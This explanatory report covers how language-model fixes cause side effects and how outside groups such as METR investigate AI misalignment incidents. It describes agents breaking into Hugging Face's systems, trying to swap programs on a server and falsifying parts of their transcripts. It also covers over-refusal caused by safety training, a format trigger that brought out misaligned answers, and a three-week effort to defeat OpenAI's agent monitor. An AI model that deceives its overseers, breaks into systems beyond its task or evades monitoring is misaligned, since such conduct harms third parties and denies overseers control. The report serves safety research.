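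*Beacon* (2025) comes closer to testing a patch, although it changed the prompt and not the weights. The researchers found each model's main form of sycophancy and added an instruction against it. Llama 3.1 8B's main problem was that emotional language in a question swayed its judgement. With the instruction, its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.67%. The share of all answers with the targeted error roughly doubled, from about 7.5% to 14.7%, and a new kind of error related to tone appeared. Most of the other models also became less accurate.

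Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code was another correction that did harm elsewhere. The company could measure that harm by removing one line and rerunning its tests. When a patch retrains a model, developers rarely publish a comparison between two versions that differ only in the patch.

Correcting one behaviour can leave similar ones almost unchanged. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), researchers altered how often a model agreed with users' mistakes by changing its activations as it wrote. In Qwen3-30B, this shifted that behaviour by an average of 16.63 percentage points, but truthful agreement and flattering praise by only about 1 point. A model can apparently represent these behaviours separately enough for a precise correction. The researchers warn that a cruder fix for "sycophancy" could also stop a model from agreeing with users who are right.

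### How often software fixes are faulty

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) measured how often repairs to ordinary software go wrong by examining fixes for bugs that had reached users of four large operating systems, including Linux. At least 14.8 to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were faulty and had affected users. The figure was 39% for fixes to concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with one another. Developers who had never worked on the relevant files made 27% of the faulty fixes.

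A faulty fix can start a series of faulty fixes. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues) examines cases in which fixing one regression accidentally introduced the next.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate of faulty fixes for language models, and the idea of a faulty fix is harder to apply to them. A retrained model may get 7% of cases newly right and 5% newly wrong, and whether that counts as faulty depends on which cases they are. But the reasons Yin and colleagues give for faulty fixes suggest that models are harder to repair safely. Concurrency bugs are difficult to fix because of interactions, and almost everything in a neural network interacts. The developers who made faulty fixes often didn't know the code well, and nobody understands a model's weights as well as a programmer can understand a source file.

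### Mixing in other examples

The simplest protection is to include examples of what the model should keep doing in the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues added safety examples to the Alpaca data. Without them, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning was 31.8%. It was 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. The examples prevented between a third and a half of the increase in harmful answers, and adding more soon stopped helping.

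In some cases, the choice of examples matters more than the number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies over-refusal caused by safety training. It builds harmless examples around the harmless parts of harmful requests, much as the simple model needed an example about killing a frozen program. Database commands such as "drop" and "inject", for instance, sound dangerous only out of context. This method limited over-refusal better than general-purpose examples did, and used far fewer examples.

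Mixing good data into the training set can also hide a fault. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a blend of 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they used a system prompt to request answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25.0%. In another test, they trained a model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 good conversations. That worked much better, but the model still gave misaligned answers to the code-like prompt 0.41% of the time.

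A related technique, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. Anthropic did this in its experiment on cheating by telling the model that cheating was allowed. Dubiński and colleagues tested the technique on data that had led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts with a particular format. They trained the model on the same data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most of the ten training runs, the model rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. With the training prompt restored, it did so nearly every time. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often caused it to claim to be Hitler.

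### Limiting how far the model can move

Developers can also restrict the update itself. For example, limiting changes to a reply's first five tokens kept most of Llama's refusals intact during harmful fine-tuning. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a method that retrains only the neurons it identifies as most closely related to sycophancy. For edits to stored facts, *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that its constrained method kept accuracy on three language tasks within 1 to 2% of the original after 500 edits, while three competing methods had collapsed. These comparisons deserve some caution because researchers usually test their own method under conditions that suit it. AlphaEdit also looked safe until others used it for thousands of edits.

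Stopping training early may be enough in some cases. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during its training on insecure code. On average, the last copy that was not yet measurably misaligned had already learned 93% of the task. Stopping early would also have worked for the simple model, which refused the harmful request well before it began refusing the harmless one. In tests with medical data, however, stopping early avoided the side effect in only 67% of cases. A developer also needs a test for the side effect to know when to stop.

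*MUSCLE* trains an updated model on a task to imitate the old version wherever the model being trained would get the next token wrong, and the standard updated version everywhere else. For the change from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.27% to 6.10% and also raised accuracy. The method worked much less well when the two versions differed greatly in ability, and between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2 the flips on HellaSwag increased slightly. It may suit patches, since a patched model is usually close in ability to its predecessor, but Echterhoff and colleagues didn't test it on them.

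### Regression suites

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass. It can stop a damaged model from reaching users, though it doesn't prevent the damage. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that businesses building on a model write suites for their own uses and group the tests by type of risk. In a small manual trial with several Claude models, database and login functions remained stable, but tasks that required structured data often broke. Some models returned errors too early, added text around code despite instructions not to, or wrote in the wrong programming language. An overall accuracy score could have missed these failures, any of which might stop a customer's software from working.

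In the same trial, one function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a test the next day. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the systems running the model, but a single failure could also be chance. Repeating each test helps distinguish a real change from chance. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question are enough for a fairly reliable comparison, at least for small models on multiple-choice questions.

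A developer can also use the results to limit the fix. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) deals with a common correction, teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer. The method lets the model decline more often only while the loss of previously correct answers, measured on held-out images, stays below a set limit. A company could set similar limits for each kind of use, with a stricter one for medical advice than for film recommendations.

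The suite still has to contain the right questions. A company that had trained a model to explain science like a rubber duck would probably test its science and its tone, but would have little reason to ask it about friendship.

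## Who investigates, and what are they allowed to see?

The company that trained a model usually investigates the model's failures, designs the patch and chooses the tests used to judge whether the patch worked. It is well placed to do this because its staff can read the logs of every run, search the training data, question the engineers who were on duty and rerun the model with one thing changed. An outsider usually needs the company's permission to do any of these things.

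The company also has a stake in the explanation, which can lose it customers, help somebody sue it, draw a regulator's attention or reveal a training method to a rival. It has some incentive to be honest, since engineers need the real cause to stop a failure, and the company loses credibility when the next incident proves its explanation wrong. But it has reason to prefer blaming a misconfigured server, which is easy to fix and casts little doubt on its other products, over a model that knowingly exceeds its instructions, which may be running in all of those products.

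Readers can allow for this by asking how often the company would give the same explanation if it were false. Suppose a bug and a fault in the model are equally likely causes. When the cause is a bug, the company blames a bug 90% of the time and the model 10% of the time. When the cause is the model, the company blames a bug 40% of the time and the model 60% of the time. The company is then right about 69% of the time when it blames a bug (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4)) and about 86% of the time when it blames the model (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1)).

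Anthropic's revised account of its 2026 hacking incidents therefore deserves some extra credit. In July the company called them closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that its models had been misaligned. Outside scrutiny also seems to have helped. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with the evaluator METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They might have found the missing set anyway. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

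### How aviation investigators use the companies' expertise

When an airline's plane crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, leads the investigation instead of the airline. The Board can't know every aircraft as well as its makers do, so it appoints *parties* to help, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. Their specialists examine wreckage and flight data under the direction of the Board's investigators. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party.

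The parties help establish the facts and can propose findings, but the Board does the analysis itself, and its members vote on the *probable cause*. After the Asiana crash at San Francisco, Boeing stressed the crew's mistakes in its submission, while Asiana also blamed the design of the plane's automatic throttle. The Board adopted neither company's proposed findings in full. It named the crew's mismanagement of the approach as the probable cause, and its list of contributing factors included the complexity of the plane's automation and the inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training.

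Federal law also bars people from using the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Lawyers can still use much of the factual material, though, and a manufacturer that expects to be sued may be careful about what its engineers volunteer. But the Board can subpoena records, and no party can stop it from publishing.

The Board can't order anyone to carry out its recommendations, but it also doesn't pay for repairs, so its investigators have less reason to stop at a cause that is cheap to fix.

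METR, a non-profit, has no such powers and can investigate inside an AI company only if the company lets it in.

### What METR proposed in July 2026

METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR wanted companies to record such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions.

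The first group concerns the agents' behaviour. Investigators would find out which models were involved, what safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether they colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The second group of questions is about causes: whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned measures would reliably address the root causes. A customer or regulator deciding whether to trust a patch needs the last answer most. That answer depends on the others, because nobody can judge whether a fix removes a cause in training without some idea of what that cause was.

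METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. For deeper investigations, it suggested retraining the model without part of the data. It accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but said a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner.

### Six days at OpenAI

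The next day, METR agreed to a much narrower investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

| | METR's proposal | What METR and Redwood got at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Models | Run every model involved | No use of the main one |
| Records | Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete by the third visit |
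| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth |
| Origins in training | Search the data, and perhaps retrain | Out of scope |
| Planned fixes | Judge whether they address the causes | Out of scope |

The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a reasonable question, and METR answered that the impossible tasks had contributed. But it gave the investigators a reason to examine how far the test was to blame, and the agreement did not cover the role of training.

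OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which affected what METR could conclude. Agents had written easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and tried to make a server deliver these in place of the originals. METR never saw them succeed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later said in *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that according to OpenAI's own report, agents running on a different model built on this work and apparently managed the swap on 19 July. METR hadn't seen that report before publishing its own account. METR's account was accurate for the period it covered, but someone who read only that account might think the agents' attempt had failed.

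The main model was unavailable because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and OpenAI says its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible way to contain a model that had broken into other companies' systems, but it prevented the most useful experiments. Because the model was encrypted rather than deleted, OpenAI may still be able to run it for a later investigation on a machine with no network connection.

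OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could still describe the terms of its access and say whether it believed important information had been removed without adequate description. It reported none beyond the omissions it noted. The private version of its report quoted the agents' chains of thought more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. The paraphrasing makes METR's interpretations harder to check, especially since the agents wrote in clipped phrases that the investigators sometimes couldn't understand.

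Six days was too short for METR to fully investigate even the questions that OpenAI had allowed. The team searched the full set of transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, but didn't have time to read much of the resulting analysis for three of them. AI agents did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

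### Was the investigation independent?

Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the period under investigation, limited the questions and controlled what METR could publish, yet could still tell the public it had allowed an independent investigation. One argued that METR should have withdrawn when it couldn't examine how the agents' cooperation began. OpenAI had already announced the assessment, so a public withdrawal would have embarrassed the company and might have won METR better terms.

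METR argues in its defence that bringing in outsiders early was valuable and that OpenAI was forthcoming. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit but invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the records. METR took no payment for the work.

METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators after the next incident. They made the unusual admission that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their claims and conclusions. OpenAI had also given feedback on the report's emphasis and tone.

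METR's findings are the best evidence that OpenAI didn't dictate them. METR disagreed with the company about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and reported that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. If METR had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. But the admission is a reason to give less weight to what the report leaves out or mentions only mildly. Unlike Boeing, which must submit to Safety Board investigations, an AI company can refuse METR's next request.

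Money seems to be a smaller problem. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. A well-funded investigator can afford to lose a contract, but it still can't examine records that a company won't share.

The narrow scope also left gaps that neither report filled. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's account showed little reflection on the company's decision-making and safety culture. None of METR's seven questions covered those subjects. Readers therefore have no independent account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June after finding the agents' message board.

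Outsiders later examined one of OpenAI's safeguards. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. These findings show why an outside investigation should also examine the planned fixes. They don't refute OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack, because a system can recognise a known attack and miss others.

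### What came of the inquiry at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic offered METR better terms to investigate Anthropic's hacking incidents. Anthropic said that METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that Anthropic employees could share confidential information with METR. The agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. Anthropic also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can check Anthropic's interpretation of it.

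No findings seem to have appeared yet. METR's list of updates on 23 November had no report on the incidents, but this is weak evidence because the list also omitted METR's August report on OpenAI. If the eight weeks began around the announcement, they ended in early November, though METR may have extended the work.

METR's other work at Anthropic gives some idea of what a report might contain. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices, although Anthropic could still require some redactions.

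The terms differed even among METR's reviews of Anthropic that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of that report. An earlier agreement let Anthropic veto publication, but it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on deeper access but was redacted much more heavily. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

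So investigators with deeper access can make better-informed judgements, but readers are less able to check them. METR could at least say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It could also disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

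Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. The argument also applies to post-incident explanations. If METR reported that a particular reward had caused Mythos 5's recklessness but couldn't describe the reward, the public might reasonably believe the report. But engineers at other companies wouldn't know whether they were using the same reward.

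### What each kind of access can settle

More access allows an investigator to answer different questions, as well as to answer the same questions with more confidence.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Whether the company's account is consistent and fits outside records | Whether the company left something out |
| Selected transcripts | That a behaviour occurred | How common it was |
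| Nearly complete transcripts | The order of events and how often agents did something | What the agents would have done in other conditions |
| Interviews and internal messages | What staff knew and why they acted | Why the model acted |
| Use of the model | Which changes to the prompt or environment alter the behaviour | How the model acquired the tendency |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded similar behaviour | Whether those rewards produced the tendency |
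| Retraining | Whether removing an ingredient reduces the behaviour | Whether the result holds for other models |

METR had the first three at OpenAI and part of the fourth. It could therefore estimate how many agents joined the attack, but could only infer their reasons from what they wrote. With access to the model, METR could have tested its view that the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer, by giving half of them an accurate description of the scorer, telling the others nothing, and comparing how many in each group tried to break into outside systems. If the description made no difference, that would count against METR's explanation.

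Complete records are useful even for simple questions. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person. A random sample of 30 transcripts would have about an 87% chance of including none of them, and an investigator with only that sample could report that no agent considered it. A sample the company selected is even harder to interpret, because outsiders can't calculate what it is likely to have missed.

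Other evidence is sometimes more useful to investigators than access to the model. If the question is why nobody stopped a test, they would learn more from briefly interviewing the on-call engineer and reading their messages from that day than from studying the model's weights for a month. Investigators also need records from before the patch, because a company that retrains a model without keeping a copy of the old version can't show anyone what the patch changed.

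Several companies may also hold parts of the evidence. When a business builds an agent on another company's model, the model's developer has the training records, but the business has the system prompt and the logs of what the agent's tools did, so neither can investigate the whole failure alone. A public investigator with the power to demand records could combine the evidence from both.

### What the law requires companies to explain

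The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who follow it must analyze the root cause of an incident, including the model outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, such as safeguard failures. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, which could leave time for the kind of investigation METR proposed. But the company writes the analysis itself, and the code doesn't require an outsider to check it.

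The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model or its source code. The law allows far more access than METR got at OpenAI. But the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the Commission's powers may not cover it.

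Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, a provider must inform the authorities of a serious incident before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A similar rule for general-purpose models would stop a patch from destroying the evidence needed to judge it. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, so that a company doesn't have to leave a dangerous model running until it has notified the authorities.

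American state laws require much less. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to identify a cause or describe a fix. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours but requires similar information.

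California also exempts these reports from its public records law. Companies may be more candid in confidential reports, but other developers can't learn from them. In aviation, by contrast, the Safety Board publishes its findings and the law limits their use in court.

False explanations can be illegal even where no law requires an explanation. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with an exception for statements made in good faith. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products, such as "We have fixed the problem." A company that had tested its fix only by replaying the original failure might struggle to show a reasonable basis for that claim.
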